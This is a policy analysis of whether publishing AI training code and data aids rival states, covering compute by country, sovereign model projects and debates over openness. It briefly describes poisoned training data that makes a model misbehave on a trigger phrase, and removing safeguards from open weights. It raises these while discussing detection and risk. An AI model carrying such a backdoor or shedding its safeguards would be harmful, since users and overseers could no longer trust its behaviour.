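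The secrecy has lasted, but the lead has not grown as Aschenbrenner expected, at least among public models. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish its method. About four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Two years on, the best open-weight models still trail the best public closed ones by months, and most of them are Chinese. So a good deal of published know-how flows out of China, as when IFM borrowed from DeepSeek and Qwen.

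Public models may not show the whole gap, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Aschenbrenner's gap could be growing inside the laboratories, where outsiders cannot measure it.

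### What Anthropic kept out of a public assessment

The evidence on those unreleased models comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

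Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, improvements in how well the company uses its processors and data, and records of which staff had contributed to progress.

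Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the same post, he called the information commercially sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the company had obvious reasons to keep its methods from OpenAI and Google, whether or not any state would read about them.

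The decision still shows that a leading developer thinks know-how can help its competitors even as measurements and descriptions without code. This is plausible, because a competitor that learns what is working and what has failed can move its people and processors to the more promising research and avoid repeating the failures. When RAND's researchers coded their workshop notes, they likewise counted knowledge of what does not work among the features of an insight, along with the possibility of sharing it in a 30-minute call.

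### From secret methods to published code

Anthropic, Aschenbrenner and RAND are mainly concerned with methods that a laboratory has not published. Some of their conclusions do not apply to the training code of a model that anyone can already download.

Estimates of how much a secret is worth apply least to published methods. A state that steals a secret method gains an advantage over everybody who lacks it, but publication gives the method to that state's rivals on the same day, so the state becomes more capable without necessarily gaining on them. The leading laboratories gain the least from publication, so it moves the advantage away from developers with good methods and towards anyone with many processors. A government that wants to keep its own laboratories ahead has reason to object, even if no single rival benefits more than the others.

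Published code also tends to be older. By the time a developer releases a model, its researchers are usually working on the next one, and other laboratories may have had months to work out their methods. If a state would have rebuilt the method in two months, the 25,000 processor-years in the earlier example fall to about 8,300. Developers also choose what to publish, and a company has strong reason to withhold what it values most. Anthropic's redactions are therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen if a comparable developer published its current training code, but a poor guide to the releases of Ai2 or IFM.

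The contrast between using a model and being able to build one also applies to published methods, because it depends on what a method is for, not on whether it is secret. The condition about compute, data and engineers applies too. Publication makes that condition easier to meet in one respect, because a downloader gets the whole method with instructions, while a thief often gets only fragments.

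RAND recommends dividing know-how among separate teams so that no single insider can collect all of it. In its example, a researcher who curates data wants to know about the training recipe. At the third of RAND's five security levels and above, that researcher gets only a sanitized summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. A fully open release instead puts the recipe, the data-processing programs and the data in one place. For a state whose engineers have trained only small models, a complete recipe that is a year old could easily be more useful than a fragment of the newest one, because the engineers could run it and learn from the results.

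## The view that code and data should be published even if rivals read them

A complete release helps both outside researchers and foreign laboratories by showing how the developer made the model. Supporters of full publication accept that rivals will read the release, but argue that outsiders need the code and data to find out what a model learned and why. They also argue that a rival with enough computing power to exploit the release would gain little from it.

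### What outsiders can learn from code and data

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research questions by what a scientist needs to answer them. Open weights are enough to measure a model's performance, compare it with another model, and do much of the research into its internal mechanisms. The scientific case for publishing code and data is therefore narrower than the case for openness in general. It rests mostly on questions about how training produced the finished model, for which researchers may need the data, the checkpoints or the gradients (the values the training program uses to adjust each weight).

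Publishing training data helps outsiders judge what a model's test score means. If the model saw the test questions during training, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. Anyone with the data can search it for the questions, but without it outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. *Instella* (2025), a report on a fully open model, says that withholding data "makes data contamination difficult to audit". This problem affects ministries trying to judge how far a rival's model has advanced, as well as universities.

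Open data also lets people look for the source of a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest word-for-word matches with an output and ranks the documents that contain them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared this tool with another method on program code in which the testers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how near the top it ranked the true source, because every renamed variable breaks a match. Open data therefore makes tracing possible but not always reliable, and even a perfect match does not prove that the passage caused the output.

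The most serious discovery came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material in LAION, an image dataset that developers of both open and closed models regularly use. The civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2024), told NTIA that this discovery "would not have been possible if that data set were not open". Thiel was an outsider, and his finding mattered to companies that had never published anything about their own data. The same kind of search could turn up poisoned data, meaning text that somebody planted to make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. A tester with only the weights would have to find the phrase by luck or clever probing. Even with the data, a searcher needs some idea of what to look for.

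Checkpoints and data together let researchers study training as it happens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Pythia, a family of 16 models that EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained all of them on the same data in the same order and published checkpoints, so a difference between a small model and a large one cannot come from the data. Researchers can also change part of the data, train again and see how the model changes. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which a model's internal state changed abruptly while it trained on more data of a similar kind. Finished weights don't show when such a change happened, so a safety researcher who wants to know when a model picked up a dangerous ability or a bad habit needs the earlier versions too.

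### What supporters told NTIA

In its consultation, NTIA asked about benefits as well as risks, including how the benefits change when data and source code are public. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing models and datasets, addressed both. It called the release of training data, and especially of test data, "usually a net positive from a risk perspective", because the data helps outsiders find a model's weaknesses. It listed studies of memorised private information, hateful content, sexual images made without consent, and the side effects of data filters.

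Hugging Face supported some limits on publication. It acknowledged problems with copyright and privacy, and it favoured limiting access to collections of harmful examples, which people need to fine-tune a model for harmful uses. It also cited StarCoder 2, a model for writing code, whose developers removed known malware from its training data to make misuse harder.

GitHub (2024), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, distinguished malicious use from reckless use, such as using a model for a task it is unsuited to. GitHub argued that more openness about code and data reduces reckless use because buyers can make better decisions. A hospital, for example, could check whether the training data covered patients like its own. The argument is sound, but it concerns accidents and poor judgement rather than deliberate misuse by a hostile state.

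CDT made a legal argument that applies better to code than to weights. US appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech, partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and one of these rulings concerned export controls on encryption software. CDT considered the status of weights less certain because nobody can read them in this way. The common claim that open-source software is safer because many people inspect it also applies better to code and data. CDT warned that the comparison is imperfect for weights, because people cannot read them and attackers have no reason to update them when somebody publishes a fix.

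The broadest group was the least committed to full publication. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) had signatories as different as Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, and Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models. They argued that focusing on weights can mislead, and that the government should also consider whether training data and code are public. They expected the benefits for medicine and climate science to be greatest if developers also shared the training data. They wanted a strong bias towards openness, but also short delays and tests before a release, matched to its risk.

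Hugging Face and GitHub have a commercial interest in the answer because they run the platforms where developers publish code and data. The working group's members signed in a personal capacity, and their agreement that components beyond weights matter is probably stronger evidence.

### The industry letter of July 2026

More than two years later, over 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Hugging Face and GitHub, but not Anthropic. The letter is about open weights, apart from a request that policymakers invest in "shared training assets (datasets, tools, evaluation frameworks)". That would put public money into common resources but would not commit any company to publishing its own recipe. Google and OpenAI keep both the weights and the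 recipes of their best models private.

Most of the letter's arguments justify publishing only weights. The signatories want businesses to be able to adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch, and businesses need only the weights to do that. They also want the people who defend computer networks to have models as capable as the attackers', which again requires only weights. Their argument about scrutiny also applies to code and data, because if more people can find flaws by examining a model, still more could find them by examining its data and training programs. The letter is therefore good evidence that much of the American industry supports open weights, but almost no evidence that it supports publishing code and data.

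### Who loses most from secrecy

The strategic argument for publication is that secrecy greatly hinders everyone except rich states, which it does little to stop. GitHub told NTIA that states could already build powerful models from scratch, citing government-supported projects in the United Arab Emirates and China that had published models with more than 100 billion parameters. It also suggested that well-resourced actors might be able to work out how to match a closed model just by seeing what it can do. DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, fits that suggestion quite well.

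CDT reported that small technology firms depend heavily on free models trained by others, and that restrictions would hurt them most. Withholding a data pipeline would delay a capable state by some months, but a university group with three engineers might never be able to build its own.

This is a good argument, but its supporters' evidence doesn't fully establish the part about states. Hugging Face told NTIA that states don't need open-weight models because they would probably prefer to build their own. But a state that builds its own models is the kind that can use training code and data. GitHub's examples show that two states could train large models, but K2 Horizon's low score shows that a large model isn't necessarily a good one.

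CDT acknowledged more candidly that open release gives some new advantage to anyone, including China, who wants to build AI without relying on a few companies. It argued that China already had strong open models and could download others from France or the United Arab Emirates, whatever the United States did. That argument has become stronger for weights since 2024, but it is weaker for training recipes because most Chinese developers do not publish theirs either.

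Universities also gain less than the argument suggests. Solaiman and colleagues point out that computing resources are heavily concentrated in industry. Most university groups can store a large dataset and read the code, but can train only small models. A middle tier of companies could do much more with published code and data. Hugging Face cited a report that one such company, the software firm Databricks, had trained a competitive model for about $10 million. The largest developers use published material too. According to Solaiman and colleagues, EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, contributed to Meta's LLaMA. Meta could have collected its own text, but it evidently found some value in an existing collection.

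### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, raised a different problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The paper separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each has different consequences. Bostrom thought that more openness about code and science would probably do good in the short and medium term, but he was concerned about the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. This problem remains even if openness benefits far more people than it endangers.

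If every developer has the same algorithms or even the same code, he argued, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the front, and the leader will lose the option to pause. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a year's lead could wait and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful competitor. The leader will also lose the option to accept a safety measure that makes the system worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

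Bostrom's argument applies directly to states with large data centres. Computing power is easier to buy than a scientific breakthrough, and governments can control it to some extent, so equal access to code would tend to favour those who are already rich and powerful. A developer that also published its data would remove one of the two differences that Bostrom expected to remain. But he also thought that small groups can compete more easily when they don't have to discover everything themselves. Which effect is larger depends on whether hardware or ideas are scarcer.

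The oldest reply from supporters of openness is that a monopoly would be worse. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one small group captures the benefits, but he thought many powerful actors might also find it harder to coordinate against dangerous technologies.

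A second reply is that the situation has changed since 2017, when, according to Chatham House, open-source approaches still seemed to be on the rise. The leading developers have since become secretive, yet the best open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by only about four months, less than the six months in Bostrom's example. The developers that publish full recipes today are too far behind for those recipes to bring anyone level with the leaders. This is a good defence of what Ai2 and IFM do, but a poor one of full publication by a leading laboratory, because its unreleased models may be further ahead than the public ones and its code could remove much of that lead.

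The two sides also disagree about how much openness would help safety research. Bostrom expected researchers to share most safety work anyway, so extra openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. Supporters can answer that outsiders cannot study the training of today's leading models at all, so they would gain a great deal from publication. Both could be right, since the same training code is useful for both kinds of research.

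### Supervised access instead of publication

A response to Bostrom published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technology, argues for a compromise in which developers decide separately whether to publish each kind of information. Bostrom favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety work and oversee a project's plans. One way to do this is supervised access, in which a developer or an independent host keeps the code and data on its own machines and approved researchers run searches and experiments there.

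Controlled access already exists on a small scale. BigScience, the project behind the multilingual model BLOOM, required researchers to apply for access to its training data. Hugging Face recommended both application requirements like this and search tools that let people query a dataset without getting a copy. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group listed what testers might need, including checkpoints, training data, fine-tuning code and logs of how people use the model. The table shows how far controlled access could replace publication.

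| Purpose | Weights alone | Supervised access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether test questions were in the data | Indirect signs only | Yes, with a search tool | Yes |
| Find illegal or planted material | Rarely | Yes, if the host allows the search | Yes, without asking anyone |
| Study how abilities develop during training | No | Yes, with checkpoints and time on the host's processors | Yes, for models the researchers can afford to train |
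| Repeat the training run | No | Only on the host's machines | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Train a new model with the same programs | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Supervised access could therefore provide most of the scrutiny without giving a rival state the programs. Its main weakness is that researchers need permission. Thiel did not need LAION's approval to search its dataset for illegal material, but a company might refuse a search that could embarrass it. CDT cites an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms to deter some kinds of testing. An independent host would help, and so would a legal right to access. The working group also expected slow approval, privacy and liability problems, and disputes over who pays.

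Supervised access would also do little for people who want to build models. A start-up or a laboratory in an allied country gains most from what the last row of the table lists, and so does a rival state with a large data centre. Supervision can separate auditors from builders, but a developer that wants to help only friendly builders would have to choose its recipients one by one and trust them not to pass the code on.

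## Which states have the compute, and what they lack

How much training code and data would help a state depends on whether it has the compute for a large training run and whether its engineers already know how to carry one out.

Many governments could afford the roughly 2,000 H100s it would take to repeat the pretraining of K2 Horizon's largest model in a month. Training a model that competes with the best takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. A state with only enough chips for the smaller run would have to use a frontier developer's code at a reduced scale.

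Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. The measure excludes memory, networking and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas.

### How the world's chips are divided

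In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing power in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, added up individual clusters and put about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. The two estimates are close for the United States but differ more for China.

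Neither count shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these clusters remotely through cloud services. Ownership is also more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so some of the chips in other countries belong to American companies.

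Much less is known about the computing resources of Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian search company Yandex disclosed in 2021 that its largest cluster had about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, equal to roughly 500 H100s. That cluster could repeat K2 Horizon's pretraining in about four months, but the figure is five years old. Iran and North Korea have announced nothing clearly comparable. US chip rules put all three countries in the same group as China, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, so they would have to smuggle or rent most of the advanced chips they use.

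### China has the skill and is short of chips

Chinese companies buy Chinese chips, import the foreign ones that both governments permit, smuggle others, and rent time on machines abroad. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total from all these sources at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling, a separate Epoch AI report estimates Huawei's production, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates rentals.

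| Source of China's compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Period | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Up to the end of 2025 | 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's output, or up to 6% at the extremes |
| Machines rented abroad | 1 to 1.2 million | Autumn 2026 | Two models that roughly agree; ChinaTalk calls its own numbers illustrative |
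| All sources | 4.6 million | October 2026 | Depends on estimates as rough as those above |

The rows do not add up to the total because they cover different periods and leave out legal imports and other Chinese chipmakers. The range for smuggling is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of it authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

The supply of rented chips may soon shrink. Since 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. In ChinaTalk's model, every tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes Tencent's president, Martin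 Lau, telling investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Even so, 760 H100s could repeat K2 Horizon's pretraining in about eleven weeks, so the rule restricts frontier runs much more than runs of the kind that public recipes describe.

Chinese chips will not fill the gap soon. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei also cannot get enough of the fast memory its chips need. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Prices reflect the shortage. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

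China appears to trail the United States less in skill than in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times China's computing power for training, yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only about six and a half months. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about seven months. Distillation of American models accounts for some of this closeness, but Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the House select committee on China that it is not a full explanation, because distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

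The best Chinese laboratories therefore have little to learn from a release like K2 Horizon, which borrowed from DeepSeek and Qwen. A leading American developer's training code could be very valuable to them, especially under chip controls, because a method that halves the computation in a run partly makes up for missing chips. ChinaTalk asks whether the new rule will lead Chinese laboratories to try harder to learn about American laboratories' algorithmic progress.

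Chinese laboratories could use American code most easily on Nvidia chips, whether rented or smuggled. Code for large runs depends on how the machines connect. The K2 Team, for example, splits each layer of its largest model across groups of eight processors, because only the fast links inside one server can carry that much traffic. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system, so its engineers would probably want to divide a model differently. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. A Chinese laboratory moving to domestic chips would have to rewrite much of any American code, but could keep the data filters and the order of training stages.

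### The UAE bought compute first and know-how later

The United Arab Emirates is the best test of whether money and chips are enough. In 2023 the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens without needing its own data centre, using up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud.

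It did need engineers, who began writing the training code and data pipeline in August 2022 and started training in December. They wrote their own code but followed the architecture of PaLM, which Google had described in a paper. They checked each of Google's choices on small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which took between a night and a few days to train on 32 to 64 processors. A state with a good paper to work from and some competent staff could therefore start a large training run within months.

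Falcon-180B performed well but took a lot of compute to train. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked it among the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large, though the ranking was their own and rested on tests of the model before any fine-tuning. They also reported that it improved on Meta's Llama 2. Pretraining took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times what Llama 2's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens imply. Money and chips produced a good model for 2023, but a better training recipe might have required considerably less of both.

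The UAE's later work supports this reading. Pretraining K2 Horizon's largest model took little more than half as many operations as pretraining Falcon-180B, yet the newer model can search the web, use software tools and work in a terminal, which no model of 2023 did well. Much of the improvement comes from methods that others had published in the meantime, such as DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design, and from downloaded models that wrote some of the training material. The K2 Team also started from DeepSeek-V3's published batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights), then tested small models and chose about half that batch size for the large one.

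Hiring also helped. The Institute of Foundation Models, founded in May 2025, works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI. Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* lists continued reliance on expatriate talent among the UAE's weaknesses. The UAE's case therefore doesn't show how much of the institute's knowledge came from publications and how much its staff brought with them. People who have already trained large models are also better at using a published recipe.

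Each K2 model depended less on foreign weights than the one before. The first K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Its successor in January 2026 started from the institute's own *K2-V2*. WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) calls the successor the UAE's first fully sovereign reasoning model, but some of its science questions still came from a dataset that Nvidia published.

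Some of the most useful experience is knowing what goes wrong in a large training run. While pretraining the largest K2 Horizon model, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, often because the model's error had suddenly jumped. It published the logs of these runs along with *K2-Horizon*. In the logs, such jumps continue throughout training, and the usual warning signal appears only about ten steps before a jump. Without them, a team attempting its first large run would have to learn this on its own processors, or might abandon a run that was going normally.

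### Gulf chips under American licences

The Gulf states will soon have far more compute than these projects needed. In May 2026, the UAE received its first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips under its new agreements with Washington, according to its ambassador (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans an 84-megawatt project with Nvidia and wants more than six gigawatts of capacity by 2034.

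A site's power capacity gives a very rough estimate of how many chips it can run. Huawei gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of computing equipment at Horinger. At that rate, Humain's 84 megawatts would support about 40,000 H100-equivalents and Stargate UAE about 480,000, and Nvidia's newer chips should provide more computing per megawatt. Either site could in principle support a frontier-sized training run. However, these capacities are only planned, and not all of Stargate UAE's will be available to the government, because OpenAI and other American companies are partners in the project.

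Washington also controls the supply of advanced chips. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test* (2026) reports that G42 and Core42, the UAE's main AI computing companies, may buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies by then. It also reports that attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centre zones in the UAE. A published recipe would still work after a change in American policy, but the UAE might no longer be able to buy the chips to run it on.

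### Building at home in Switzerland and South Korea

Switzerland, a smaller state, trained its Apertus model on Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer in Lugano. The two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025. They trained its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of Alps's more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than training Falcon-180B or pretraining K2 Horizon's largest model.

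The Swiss team openly used public text collections, including Hugging Face's FineWeb, and a modified copy of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published training code. Published code and data therefore help some states that have processors. These universities had the skill to write such programs, but using published ones saved them much of the work. That help has limits, since Apertus did not bring Switzerland level with the leading developers, although the team had partly different aims, such as respecting website owners' objections to the use of their text and covering more than a thousand languages.

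South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to develop national AI models, and it made independent development a condition of state support. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry wanted models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining themselves. A fine-tuned foreign model would therefore not qualify, however well it performed.

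In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two of the competitors, NC AI and Naver Cloud, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver Cloud's removal drew wide attention because it is part of South Korea's largest internet company. Its model used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen. Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that the controversy over the model began when comparisons showed that the encoder's weights closely matched Alibaba's. The ministry cited these weights as its reason for removing Naver Cloud, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). LG AI Research ranked first, and SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage also advanced.

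Upstage had faced a similar accusation from the head of another start-up, who suspected that its Solar Open 100B derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. According to Digital Today, Upstage defended itself in a public verification, and the accuser apologised. Upstage has since published the Solar Open 2 report, which describes its in-house reinforcement learning system.

Both disputes were about copied weights. The ministry's definition seems to let developers learn from foreign papers and code as long as they train their own weights. A company under such a rule isn't allowed to simply download the best model, so training code and data become more valuable to it than weights. If more governments adopt South Korea's condition, the argument that a state with compute can always skip the training becomes weaker.

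### What governments support when they want a model soon

Other governments have accepted foreign weights. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). The model was part of GENIAC, a government programme that mainly pays for computing resources (Rakuten, 2025). Coinlive, a news site, reported that users soon found the name DeepSeek V3 in the model's configuration file. Rakuten had credited only the open-source community. The model card for a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, also lists DeepSeek V3's architecture and its 671 billion parameters.

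Rakuten almost certainly adapted DeepSeek's weights, with Japanese public money paying for part of the computing. The matching architecture alone does not prove this, since Rakuten could have trained new weights in the same design. But it planned to start its research in August 2025 and unveiled the model in December, which left little time to pretrain a model of that size. After a public backlash, Rakuten also added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, according to the technology blog KOCPC.

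Singapore also moved towards adapting foreign models. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, trained its first Sea-Lion models for South-East Asian languages from scratch in 2023, with at most 7 billion parameters. It later adapted models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a stronger foreign model gave it better results than it could have expected from another small model of its own. The experience of Japan and Singapore therefore supports the view that weights matter most, at least for governments that want a useful model in their own languages within a year.

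The documented military cases also involve weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. They needed Meta's weights and their own military text, but not Meta's training code.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, with an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Because Zhipu published the weights, a user can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This danger comes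 from the weights alone, and cooperation between Zhipu and the PLA would be weak evidence about the effects of publication, because a Chinese company can privately give its own country's military whatever it likes.

### How large the group in between is

The table sorts the states by the evidence above. The entries are rough judgements, particularly for Saudi Arabia and Russia.

| State | Could repeat a run like K2 Horizon's | Could train at frontier scale | Experience of large runs | What it mainly lacks |
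|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | More than anyone | Little |
| China | Yes | Yes, partly on rented and smuggled chips | Strong laboratories | Advanced chips |
| UAE | Yes | Probably, once planned sites open | Several runs since 2022 | Experienced staff of its own, control over its chip supply |
| Saudi Arabia | Probably | Only if its plans succeed | Limited | Experienced staff, control over its chip supply |
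| South Korea | Yes | Uncertain | Several companies | The newest methods |
| Switzerland | Yes | Not without a larger machine | One very large run | Compute, methods for the later stages of training |
| Russia | Probably, but slowly | Unlikely | Some | Advanced chips |
| Iran and North Korea | Doubtful | No | Little known | Chips and experienced staff |

The states in the middle of the table, from the UAE to Switzerland, have compute but incomplete know-how. Japan, Singapore and the larger European countries probably belong with them, which makes perhaps a dozen states. Together they have at most the 18% of chips that went to neither the United States nor China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies about 22 million at the end of 2025, so 18% would be 3 to 4 million. These governments could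 direct much less than that to a training run, because American cloud companies and private businesses own a large part of it.

The share of compute held by states other than the United States and China may not grow much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's compute in 2031 at about 5%, and that of countries outside Europe, the United States and China at about 11%. But their combined 16% would be of a much larger total, giving them many times the compute they have now, so more of them could use a frontier developer's recipe at full scale.

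Most of these states are American partners that use American chips. Publishing training code and data would therefore help many friendly governments. Among the states that most worry the US government, China's best laboratories already have most of the know-how, while Russia, Iran and North Korea seem to lack the chips. The UAE is harder to classify because the Atlantic Council describes its strategy as balancing between the United States and China.

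The least visible part of the group is inside China. The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* carries a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found over $3 billion of projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers include universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. Some projects are only plans, and the $3 billion includes buildings and power systems. Few of these buyers are likely to have engineers as good as DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, so a complete foreign training recipe could help them more than it helps the leading laboratories. Beijing could instead ask those laboratories to share their methods, but they compete with one another and have reasons to keep their best methods private.

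## How much computing power a published method saves

A state with plenty of chips but incomplete know-how gets less out of each chip than a leading developer does. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Published training code can raise a state's efficiency, and so its effective compute, without adding chips.

One way to value such a method is to ask how long other improvements would take to give the same benefit. Methods are getting more efficient all the time, so a state that never sees a particular piece of code will still reach the same effective compute later. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, it rises by gᵗ in t years. Setting gᵗ equal to m, the gain from the published method, and solving for t gives:

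months saved ≈ 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The faster the field improves, the less time any one method saves.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The best-known value of g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this progress to particular inventions and could account for a gain of about 2.1-fold a year.

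Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later made a higher estimate, that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones, so they first put the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models on one scale.

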